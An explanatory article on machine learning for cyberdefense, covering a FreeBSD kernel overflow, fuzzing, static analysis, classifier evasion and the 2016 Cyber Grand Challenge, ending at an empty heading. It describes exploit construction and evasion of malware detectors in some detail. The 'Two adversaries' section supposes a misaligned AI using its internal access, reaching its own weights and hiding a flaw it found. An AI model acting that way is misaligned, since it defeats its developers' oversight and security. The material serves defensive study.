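# Machine learning for cyberdefense as a way to reduce risks from AI

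## Vulnerabilities, attacks and the defender's tasks

Machine learning for cyberdefense uses models trained on data, rather than rules written by a programmer, to protect computer systems. These models can look for flaws in software, write fixes, and detect break-ins from records of network traffic. In 2021 and 2022, AI safety researchers proposed this as a way to reduce risks from AI itself. They reasoned that software with fewer security flaws is harder to abuse, whether by a person or by an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. Judging the proposal requires some knowledge of how software fails and how people find and fix the failures. A single flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers, illustrates most of this.

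### The life of one flaw

A server that shares files over a network has to check that requests are genuine. One FreeBSD routine did this by copying part of each incoming message into a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory, and then checking a signature. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's record of the flaw, describes how the buffer could overflow. The routine wrote 32 bytes of header into the 128-byte buffer and then copied in the sender's credential. An earlier check limited the credential to 400 bytes, but nothing checked that it would fit in the remaining 96. A sender could write up to 304 bytes (400 − 96) past the end of the buffer.

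This buffer sat on the stack, the region where a running function keeps its temporary values and the address of the code to return to when it finishes. Bytes that overflow the buffer can replace that address, letting the sender choose what the machine does next. The routine was part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploited it could control the whole machine.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not permit. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the attacker wants. Here it is a series of crafted network messages. A *proof of vulnerability* is an input that reliably triggers the flaw but need not do further harm, such as a message that only crashes the kernel. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where someone without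 permission could enter it, control it or extract data from it. FreeBSD (2026) offered no workaround in its security advisory but noted that kernels without the faulty module loaded were not vulnerable. Leaving the module unloaded therefore kept the attack surface smaller without repairing the flaw.

The flaw entered the code on 3 November 2008, first reached users in FreeBSD 8.0, and remained for more than seventeen years. Throughout that time it was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not patched. Anyone who found it could have used it against any exposed server.

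In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the flaw with the help of Claude, the company's language model. He confirmed it himself and reported it on 19 March, attaching test programs that ranged from a plain crash to full remote control. In his message, which Anthropic later published, he was a little uneasy because so simple a flaw felt like something somebody should have caught already. A *patch* is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability and should leave the program's other behaviour intact. Carlini suggested a bigger buffer, but FreeBSD's patch, *rpcsec_gss* (2026), dated 24 March, instead adds a test that the copy will fit. FreeBSD put it into seven branches of its code early on 26 March and published the advisory about three hours later.

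After the patch was published, each server stayed vulnerable until its administrator installed the update and restarted the machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines an "N-day" as a vulnerability that is known but not yet widely patched. Publication also put unpatched servers at greater risk in one respect, because the patch's public description names the faulty function and the 400-byte limit. *CVE-2026-4747* (vuln.today, 2026), an entry on a tracking site, lists public exploit code on 1 April, six days after the advisory. The code may have been out earlier, since 1 April is when the site noticed it, and many machines go longer than six days without an update.

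An attacker's opportunity thus begins when the faulty version is released and ends on each machine when that machine is patched. Attackers can also plant the flaw themselves, as someone did in the compression software XZ Utils. People who find a flaw usually keep the details private for a while so that the patch comes out before the details do. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus 45, and in this case it published the details on 2 June, 75 days after the report.

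### How a fuzzer searches

Programmers had automated methods for finding such flaws long before language models could read code. The main method is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzing needs two aids.

A *harness* is a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. For the FreeBSD routine, a harness would take a string of bytes from the fuzzer, format it as a credential and call the routine. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a well-known fuzzer, a harness must tolerate any input, run fast and behave as consistently as possible. Writing one also takes judgement, because a harness that ignored the 400-byte limit would produce crashes from 5,000-byte credentials that no real server would accept.

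A *sanitizer* is a set of checks compiled into a program that report errors such as writing outside allotted memory. Without these checks, an overflow of a few bytes can go unnoticed, because it may overwrite nothing important and the program keeps running. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, a sanitizer for C and C++, halts the program at the first bad access, so it would stop a routine like FreeBSD's at the 97th byte of the credential. It typically makes programs run at half speed. Its developers claim it raises no false alarms, and warn against building it into software released to users.

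The remaining problem is which inputs to try. LLVM's manual has a toy program that fails only if its input begins with the characters "HI!". A byte has 256 possible values, so a blind guess at three bytes succeeds about once in 256³, or 16.8 million, tries. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. An input that begins with H passes the first test and reaches code that no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer saves it and makes new inputs by altering it. Now it only has to hit on the I. The task has become three searches among 256 values each. In the run that LLVM prints, new code turned up at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the log shows the fatal input a little further on. (The fuzzer also looks at the values that the program compares, which speeds things up.)

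Real fuzzers keep finer books. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an ageing description of the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), sets out the rule. AFL divides the program into blocks and notes every pair of blocks that run one after the other. The sequences A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same blocks but contain different pairs, so AFL treats the second as new. It also counts how often each pair occurs, in bands: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A loop that runs twice where it used to run once is news, and a loop that goes from 47 rounds to 48 is not. The search then repeats a short cycle:

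1. Take an input from the queue and trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
2. Alter it many times over, by flipping bits, adding small numbers, inserting awkward values such as zero or the largest integer, deleting blocks, or splicing in pieces of another input.
3. Run each variant, and add to the queue those that produced a new pair or a new band.

For each pair seen so far, AFL picks an input that is small and quick to run. It then favours a subset of these inputs that together cover all the pairs. While there are new favoured inputs it has not yet fuzzed, AFL skips 99% of the other inputs.

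AFL reaches much more of a program's code than blind fuzzing does. In a test on a small file-patching utility, starting from a dummy text file, AFL's full method reached 1,765 blocks of code, compared with 228 for blind fuzzing in a similar number of runs. By the rule of thumb in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, a healthy fuzzing job tries more than 500 inputs a second, and most jobs still take days or weeks.

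Coverage is a poor guide to some flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had gone undetected since 2010 in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed heavily for years. It appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, while ordinary video has a handful. A likely reason fuzzing missed it is that AFL puts every count beyond 128 repetitions in the same band, so it treats a frame with 60,000 slices as no more progress than one with 200.

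### Reading the code and solving for the input

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. It needs no harness and can flag flaws in code that no test has reached. Tools differ in how deeply they analyze code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes three common ones: Semgrep mainly matches patterns in the source text, CodeQL turns the program into a database and queries it, and Infer works out a logical summary of each procedure and combines the summaries.

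A simple rule might flag every copy into a fixed-size buffer when the length of the copy comes from the network. It would have caught the FreeBSD line, but it would also have flagged the same line if the earlier check had capped credentials at 96 bytes, which would have made the copy safe. Whether the warning is right depends on code elsewhere, and analysers have to approximate what that code does. As a result, they produce *false positives*, which are reports of something that is not a flaw.

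Tang and colleagues ran seven configurations of the three tools on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half fixed. They measured how often a vulnerable snapshot drew more warnings than a fixed one, counting ties as half. Every configuration scored between 49.5% and 52.6%, about the same as chance. The measure is harsh because it counts every warning in the changed files, so a tool that flagged the right line could still score badly because of unrelated warnings. But such warnings do occur in real code. In the web software HAProxy, CodeQL gave the same overflow warning before and after a repair that was unrelated to the flagged line.

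*Symbolic execution* gives the input variables symbols instead of specific values and collects the conditions under which the program would take each path through its code, as *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) explains. A program called a solver then looks for actual values that satisfy those conditions. Let *n* be the length of the FreeBSD credential. A message reaches the copy if *n* ≤ 400, and the copy overflows if *n* > 96. Both conditions hold for *n* = 97, so the solver finds a triggering length without guessing. With the patch in place, the copy runs only if *n* ≤ 96, which contradicts *n* > 96, so no input can cause the overflow. The solver finds the triggering input for the "HI!" program just as quickly.

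Real programs have too many paths for this to work everywhere. Each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches give 2³⁰, or about a billion. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) attributes most of this growth to loops and function calls. A loop whose length depends on the input may create infinitely many paths, and limiting the number of iterations may exclude the interesting ones. Solving the conditions also takes a lot of computation, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still ranks it as the main bottleneck. A common compromise is to run the program on a concrete input and use symbols only to explore paths close to that run.

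None of these methods makes the others redundant. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on more than 100 known vulnerabilities in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*. The two groups found almost entirely different flaws, and after checking the reports by hand, the researchers concluded that no tool had found the majority. Even among flaws already reported, there was much left for a better tool to find.

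### What the defender has to do

Finding is only the first of the defender's tasks.

| Task | In the FreeBSD case | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice the missing length check | Attacker and defender |
| Validate | Show that a real client can trigger the overflow | Attacker and defender |
| Patch | Add the check without turning away genuine requests | Defender |
| Deploy | Get the new code running on every server | Defender |
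| Detect intrusions | Recognise unauthorised activity from records of network traffic or program behaviour | Defender |
| Contain | Cut off a compromised server and limit what the intruder can reach from it | Defender |

The attacker, by contrast, has to turn the flaw into an exploit and avoid notice. For a time, language models struggled to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports of flaws that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox. All proved genuine, but the model turned the flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which they introduced in April 2026, it succeeded 181 times.

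Better tools for finding vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders, but defenders benefit only if flaws are also fixed and the patches installed quickly enough, since an attacker needs just one flaw on one unpatched machine. False positives also hurt defenders more. An attacker who pursues one loses a few hours, while a defender who sends maintainers hundreds of false reports uses up the time they need for the real ones. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, as happened with fuzzers, which first raised fears of helping attackers and are now a standard part of protecting open-source code. The comparison is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells the models, and the same researchers acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

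### Two adversaries

The attacker may be a malicious person or state, or it may be a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A human attacker usually starts outside the defender's systems, has to get in through the attack surface or by tricking an insider, and works from machines the defender cannot see. A misaligned AI may start inside, on its developer's own computers, with accounts and permissions it was given for its job. It may be able to easily reach a file server that is unreachable from the internet. A thief has to get access to the machines that store the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but the AI already runs on machines that hold its own. Its developers can log what it does and switch it off, as long as the logging and the switch are secure. If they also rely on the model to look for flaws, it could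 find one and not report it.

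## Learned intrusion and malware detectors before 2021, and attacks on the detectors

An intruder who has stolen an employee's password logs in as the employee would. Unusual activity afterward, such as running commands the employee never uses or opening another department's files, may reveal the intruder. Computers record this activity in audit logs, but even a small office produces far more records than anyone can read. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model for software that checks these records for signs of intrusion, and many later intrusion detection systems followed it.

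### Profiles of normal behaviour

Denning's model keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior. It compares every new audit record with that user's profile, reports the record if it differs too much, and updates the profile as the user's habits change.

A very simple profile needs only an average and a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average. Suppose an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Software that flags anything more than four standard deviations from the average would raise an alarm on any day with 81 or more files. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most one day in 16 is that unusual, whatever the employee's work pattern, and the true share is normally much lower. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would catch intruders who open fewer files, but it would also flag more of the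 employee's own busy days.

This approach is *anomaly detection*. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts it with *signature detection*, in which people describe bad behaviour in advance and the software searches for it. Signatures work well on known attacks but tend to miss new ones. Defenders could not have written a signature for the FreeBSD overflow before March 2026, because none of them knew of the flaw. An anomaly detector might have flagged a 400-byte credential on a network where credentials were normally much shorter.

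Most unusual behaviour is innocent, though. People change jobs, work late before a deadline or install new software. A patient attacker can also shift the profile gradually, which Axelsson lists as a known problem with the method. An intruder who opens 45 files a day one week and 50 a day the next raises the average that the software compares with the following week's activity.

### The base-rate problem

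Because attacks are rare, innocent alarms are a much bigger problem than a detector's error rate suggests. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, on a network where one event in a million is an attack. Write *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

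With the numbers filled in, this becomes:

P(I | A) = 0.000001 × 0.99 / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000099

If 100 of 100 million events are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the 99,999,900 harmless events, it raises 999,999 false alarms, or about 10,100 for every true one.

The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. In this example, a better detection rate hardly helps. Raising it from 99% to 100% lowers the number of false alarms per true alarm from about 10,100 to 10,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lowers that number to about 1,010. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in a million.

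Axelsson worked through the problem for a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write a million audit records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of its alarms would be genuine. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught every intrusion.

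One security officer could in theory investigate a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep it up. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggest that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

He therefore set a target of less than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events and compared it with published test results. Two anomaly detectors based on descriptive statistics missed the target by a factor of ten or more. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a statistical model of the sequences of requests that programs make to the kernel both came close.

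In the DARPA tests, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks and left the harmless background traffic much the same. He could not check because US export rules barred him from getting the data.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, Axelsson admits that the base rate is a guess, and ten times as many attacks would mean a tenth as many false alarms per true one. He expected the opposite trend, with logs growing faster than attacks. Second, the calculation treats each event separately, whereas an intruder who stays for a week leaves many traces. If alarms were independent, requiring three flagged events together would cut a 1% false alarm rate to one in a million (0.01³) and still catch 97% of attacks that leave three traces (0.99³). But alarms are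 seldom independent, since an employee who starts a new project, for example, looks unusual all day. Combining evidence still helps, though probably much less than it would if alarms were independent.

### Good scores in the laboratory

An anomaly detector can learn from normal behaviour alone. For malware (malicious software), defenders have examples of both harmful and harmless files, so they can train a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into classes. A developer collects labelled files and turns each one into a list of numbers called *features*. For a PDF, these might be counts of the keywords that mark scripts, pages and comments. A training algorithm then chooses a weight for each feature. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and calls the file malicious if the total passes a threshold. Because the weights are based on many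 files, the classifier may recognise malware that nobody has catalogued.

Researchers reported excellent scores for such classifiers. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined how far those scores could be trusted. In one experiment, they used the features of DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, to train a classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese app markets. It reached 99.4% accuracy and caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%.

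The classifier's reliance on the web address play.google.com explains part of the drop. The address was one of the five features that counted most towards calling an app harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to tell which store an app came from. A researcher could easily make this mistake without noticing. In AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps, about 80% of apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets.

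Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware that got through rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, which is what a phone's owner would care about. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a program that calls everything harmless scores 91%.

Arp and colleagues found a similar weakness in VulDeePecker, a neural network that sorts snippets of source code into vulnerable and safe. In its training data, 96 of the 100 snippets with a 1,024-byte buffer were safe, although a buffer of any size can overflow. Its developers had cut each snippet to 50 tokens (words and symbols) and replaced numbers with placeholders. The network relied most on brackets, asterisks, commas and these placeholders. In the FreeBSD routine, placeholders would have replaced the 128-byte buffer size and the 400-byte limit, and without those figures nobody could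 tell whether the credential fits.

On the same data, a linear classifier that used only short runs of tokens caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, and it was eighteen times smaller. Its success suggests that superficial features of the snippets were enough to do well on the test without understanding the code.

KITSUNE, a network intrusion detector, also failed to beat a simpler method. It computes 115 features for each packet of traffic and passes them to 12 autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and so reproduce abnormal data badly. A thirteenth autoencoder combines their results. The simpler method counts the packets in each ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.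 At one false positive per 1,000 packets, KITSUNE detected 88.2% of the attack traffic and the simpler method detected 99.6%.

The test recording made this possible. It covers two hours on a small network of three PCs and nine household devices, with a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. When the attack starts after 74 minutes, the traffic changes abruptly and all harmless activity seems to stop. Few real intruders would be so conspicuous. Arp and colleagues argue that such an easy test cannot justify a model as complicated as KITSUNE. They do not recommend counting packets as a defence or claim that KITSUNE would miss other attacks.

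Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a related warning in a 2010 paper on network anomaly detection. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has seen before than at picking out activity that does not belong, as anomaly detection requires. They also pointed out that unusual activity is not necessarily hostile. If a detector flags a machine for sending data at three in the morning, somebody still has to work out whether this is theft or a scheduled backup. Real traffic also varies enormously, so a threshold that suits one network can produce far too many alarms on another.

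Arp and colleagues checked how common such errors were by reviewing 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Two researchers read each paper and looked for ten kinds of error. Every paper had at least three of the ten.

- In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem.
- In 73%, the model had at least some access to information it would lack in practice, for example because the researchers trained it on malware newer than the malware in the test.
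- More than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. More than half also tested only in the laboratory, and more than half paid too little attention to attacks on the model itself.
- Outright base-rate errors were less common, at 10%.

The reviewers picked the papers themselves, and some of the errors are matters of judgement, but they gave each paper the benefit of the doubt. Of the 135 criticised authors they contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 conceded that their work might suffer from at least one of the errors. Most of the errors inflate a result without making it worthless. A detector that catches 84.6% of malware rather than 96.4% is still useful if its owner knows the lower figure.

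### The detector as a target

In the work described so far, the attacker behaves the same way whether or not a detector is present. Real malware authors can test a file against the detector and change it if it is caught. Defending against this belongs to a separate field, the security of machine learning, which AI safety agendas later put under a different heading from building detectors.

| | Machine learning for security | Security of machine learning |
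|---|---|---|
| What people protect | Computers, networks and the data on them | A model, its training data and its outputs |
| Who attacks | Someone who wants to break into a system or misuse it | Someone who wants the model to give wrong answers |
| What success means | Finding real attacks with few false alarms | Keeping the model reliable on data that an attacker has chosen or altered |

The second field covers many models that have nothing to do with cyberdefense. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues first attacked a classifier that reads handwritten digits. They changed the grey levels in an image of a 3 until the classifier took it for a 7. They then applied the same method to malicious PDF files, where the model under attack was a malware detector.

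Their PDF classifiers used keyword counts as features. In each round, they trained on 500 files and tested on another 500, drawn from equal numbers of malicious and harmless documents. They allowed the attacker only to raise keyword counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one is likely to corrupt the file.

Let x⁰ be the list of keyword counts in the original malicious file and g(x) the classifier's score for a list x, with positive scores meaning "malicious". The attacker looks for

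the x that makes g(x) smallest, where every count in x is at least as large as in x⁰ and the additions total no more than d.

A file passes if its score is below zero, but the attacker aims for the lowest score available because a file that barely passes would fail again if the defender lowered the threshold slightly.

The search uses *gradient descent*, repeatedly making the small change that lowers the score fastest. This is very easy against a linear classifier because the best change is the same every time. The attacker adds the keyword whose weight points most strongly to "harmless" and moves to the next one only when the first reaches its maximum. Suppose a file scores 4.2 and each extra copy of that keyword lowers the score by 0.6. Eight copies lower it to −0.6, and the file passes with its malicious script intact. In the experiment, the keyword was usually /Linearized, which appears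 mainly in legitimate documents. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade classifiers set to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

Keeping the weights secret would not have helped much. Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which features the classifier used and what type of model it was, but had neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker gathered 100 files, recorded how the classifier labeled each one, and trained a copy on those labels. Files that fooled the copy fooled the original classifier nearly as often.

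Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Their scores were almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the search could find no downhill direction and stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards similarity to known harmless files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here the xᵢ are *n* harmless files and *k* is a function that grows as x gets closer to one of them. *h* sets how quickly *k* fades with distance, and λ sets the weight given to similarity. The new term gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and evasion succeeded far more often. The networks had looked robust only because the first attack searched poorly, so testing with that attack alone would have led to choosing the wrong detector.

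The experiment was small, and counting keywords is a crude way to recognise malware. It was also unusually easy to turn the altered counts back into a real document, by inserting comments or extra pages. With more complicated features, an attacker may know which values would fool the classifier but still struggle to build a working file that has them. The quick success against linear classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how any particular commercial product would perform. But with other file types and features, the attacker still has the basic advantage of being able to adjust the file after the defender has trained the model. Attackers have a similar advantage against language models that read logs and emails, because they write some of the text.

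A malware classifier therefore has to meet both standards in the table, but meeting one can make the other harder to meet. Biggio and colleagues suggest adding evasive files to the training data, or drawing the boundary more tightly around legitimate files so that malware has to resemble them closely. They expect that either change would probably raise the false positive rate. Axelsson's calculation shows that even a small increase can make most alarms false. In his imagined office, going from one false alarm per 100,000 events to one per 10,000 cuts the share of genuine alarms from 58% to about 12%, with the detector catching 70% of intrusions in both cases.

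## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

Even after an intrusion detector raises a correct alarm, the flaw that let the intruder in remains until somebody finds and patches it. In 2013 DARPA, the agency behind the intrusion tests that Axelsson used, opened a contest to see whether machines could do this work. Entrants had to build a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA (2016) cited an estimate that flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone discovered and patched them, and wanted machines to do both in seconds.

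More than 100 teams registered, and seven got through a qualifying round in June 2015. Their systems competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA gave each team 64 servers and cut the machines off from outside contact, so the teams could only watch. The systems played 96 rounds in nine hours and twelve minutes, according to the timestamps in *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event.

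### Programs without source code

All seven systems defended copies of the same network programs, up to 15 at a time and 82 over the day. The organisers had commissioned the programs for the contest with vulnerabilities built in. The systems received only *binaries*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A binary of the FreeBSD routine would contain the instructions that copy bytes into the buffer, but no line declaring that the buffer holds 128 bytes. An analyser has to infer the size from how the program uses the memory.

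The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs ask an operating system for services, such as sending data or reserving memory, through *system calls*. Linux has more than 300 and DECREE had seven, none of which dealt with files. This greatly helps symbolic execution, because someone has to model what each call does before a tool can reason about programs that use it. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the team, which built one of the finalists, thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

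A system could score an attack in the final in two ways, and a crash alone was not enough. It could crash the program with two processor registers holding values it had agreed with the referee beforehand, which showed that it controlled where the program went next. Or it could make the program leak four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which stood in for stealing something like a password.

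### What a patch cost

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. For each program in each round, a team earned

score = 100 × availability × security × attack

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. The referee tested whether the team's copy still worked and how much extra time and memory it used, and counted whichever result was worse.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival broke into the team's copy that round, and 1 if any did.
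- **Attack** was 1 + *k*/6, where *k* is how many of the six rivals the team broke into.

The most a team could earn from one program in one round was therefore 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 400 points.

Patching a program could lower a team's score. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), a patch that a team submitted in one round went live two rounds later. In the round between, the program was offline and scored zero, and rivals could download the patched copy to look for weaknesses. A patched program could use up to 5% more time or memory than the original without penalty. Teams knew about this allowance, but DARPA did not tell them how quickly the score fell beyond it.

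Suppose a system exploits a program to break into two of its six rivals, while one rival breaks into the system's copy of the same program. The system earns 100 × 1 × 1 × (1 + 2/6) = 133 points for that program. It then submits a patch and earns nothing for the program in the next round. After that, if the patch stops the attack and stays within the allowance, the system earns 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.33 = 267 points a round. If the patch slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.8, the system earns 213.

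Whether this was worth doing depended on the rivals. The table gives the total for the ten rounds after the patch is submitted, assuming that the system's own attacks keep working throughout. DARPA planned to keep every program in play for at least ten rounds.

| Choice | A rival breaks in every round unless patched | No rival can break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 1,333 | 2,667 |
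| Patch, availability 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Patch, availability 0.8 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Patch, availability 0.5 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A patch that halved availability was worse than no patch. Even a perfect patch was worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in was above 20%, and a patch with availability 0.8 needed a chance of 56%. Both figures fall over a longer run, because the one round that the program spends offline for patching matters less. Price and colleagues report that competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. The better plan was to patch a program only after a successful attack.

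These odds reflect the penalties that DARPA chose. A team whose program was broken into lost half its points for that program in that round, which is very mild compared with losing control of a real file server. An administrator would gladly take a real server offline for five minutes to prevent a break-in.

### How Mayhem worked

The winning system, Mayhem, was built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports that the company spent two years preparing Mayhem and put much of that effort into its symbolic executor. David Brumley, the company's chief executive, describes the finished system in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018).

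Mayhem first looked for crashes by using a fuzzer and the symbolic executor together. The fuzzer was faster, but the symbolic executor could get past exact checks that a fuzzer seldom passes by guessing. When the symbolic executor found an input that reached a promising part of the code, it passed that input to the fuzzer. By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but the fuzzing share includes bugs that the fuzzer could reach only with the symbolic executor's help.

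The next job was to turn crashes into exploits. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) had described an earlier version of Mayhem that attached a working exploit to every bug it reported. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), from a rival team, gives a worked example of such a method. A function reads a name into a 20-byte buffer without checking the name's length, and the return address lies just after the buffer. A long run of the letter A crashes the program. The system replays the crash with a symbol for each input byte and finds that the return address now consists of bytes 21 to 24 of the input. It then requires the first 20 bytes to be the attacker's code and the next four to be that code's address. A solver produces an input that meets both conditions, and that input is the exploit.

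For defence, Mayhem prepared several patched versions of each program. Some patches added general hardening, which makes many kinds of exploits harder whether or not anyone has found a flaw. For example, a hardened function can keep a secret value next to its return address and stop the program if an overflow changes that value. Other patches added a check where Mayhem had found a bug. Mayhem also generated test inputs from the original program and replayed them on each version to measure what the patch broke or slowed down.

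Finally, Mayhem chose which version to deploy, if any. Brumley writes that it might not deploy a patch with 5% overhead unless someone seemed to be attacking the program. Mayhem could keep running software with a known vulnerability, which was sometimes the better option under the rules.

### A rival that patched too much

Shellphish, a group of hackers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish largely in three months. Its attacking half worked in much the same way, combining AFL with a symbolic executor. Mechanical Phish came third, although it broke into 15 different programs, more than any other finalist. Team Shellphish also report that rivals broke into fewer of its programs than of any other finalist's.

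The difference came from Mechanical Phish's patches and when it used them. It relied on general hardening and made no use of what it knew about a particular flaw, so it could patch a program without first finding a flaw. A few hours before the final began, the team told it to field every patch as soon as it ran well enough. As a result, it kept losing points for rounds in which programs were offline for patching, even when nobody was going to break into those programs.

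Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later estimated how Mechanical Phish would have scored under other patching policies. Its real score was 254,452 points. With the same attacks and no patches, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched only the programs for which it had its own exploit, it would have scored 271,506 and won by about 1,500 points. The team rightly point out that nobody knew beforehand how few programs would be exploited, but by these estimates the patches, though a very effective defence, lowered Mechanical Phish's score by more than 12,000 points.

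Some of the hardening was also less practical than it looked. To make very small programs less sensitive to measurement, DARPA had padded each one with a PDF file and a calculation that ran over it. Teams discovered that they could remove both and use the freed resources for defences. Price and colleagues found that many patched programs consequently used fewer resources than the originals, although the performance rule was meant to encourage small, specific repairs. Shellphish's patches also contained a back door, in case a rival copied them, and an instruction that froze both a common analysis tool and the organisers' own display.

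### The results

DARPA's audit confirmed Mayhem in first place ($2 million), Xandra in second ($1 million) and Mechanical Phish in third ($750,000). In *the only winning move*, the pseudonymous analyst fuzzyll (2016) extracted the scores from DARPA's published data and compared them with those of a hypothetical system that did nothing throughout the contest.

| System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
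| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) | 262,036 |
| *Idle system (imaginary)* | | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne) | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt (Athens, Georgia) | 236,248 |

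Five of the seven finalists scored lower than a system that did nothing would have, according to fuzzyll's estimate. That estimate may overstate the idle system's score, since some attacks that failed against patched rivals would have worked on it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues assumed that an exploit would keep working against the idle system once anyone had launched it, and estimated its score at 255,678, which would still have placed it third.

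Mayhem did little for much of the day. It began to receive game data too slowly and stopped finding new exploits. By fuzzyll's round-by-round figures, it was about 11,700 points ahead of the idle system after the first 30 rounds and finished about 11,500 ahead. The two earned identical scores from round 71 to round 94. Mayhem won because it did well in the first third of the contest and because, as it happened, it did not patch after that.

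The final was also a poor test of the patches. In the qualifier, the organisers had attacked every submission with exploits for the flaws they had planted, and a system that blocked none of them scored zero. In the final, only competitors attacked, so on the 62 programs that none of them exploited, a good patch, a useless patch and no patch earned the same security score. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the organisers' attacks would have given teams more reason to defend and better shown what their systems could do.

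### Against human players

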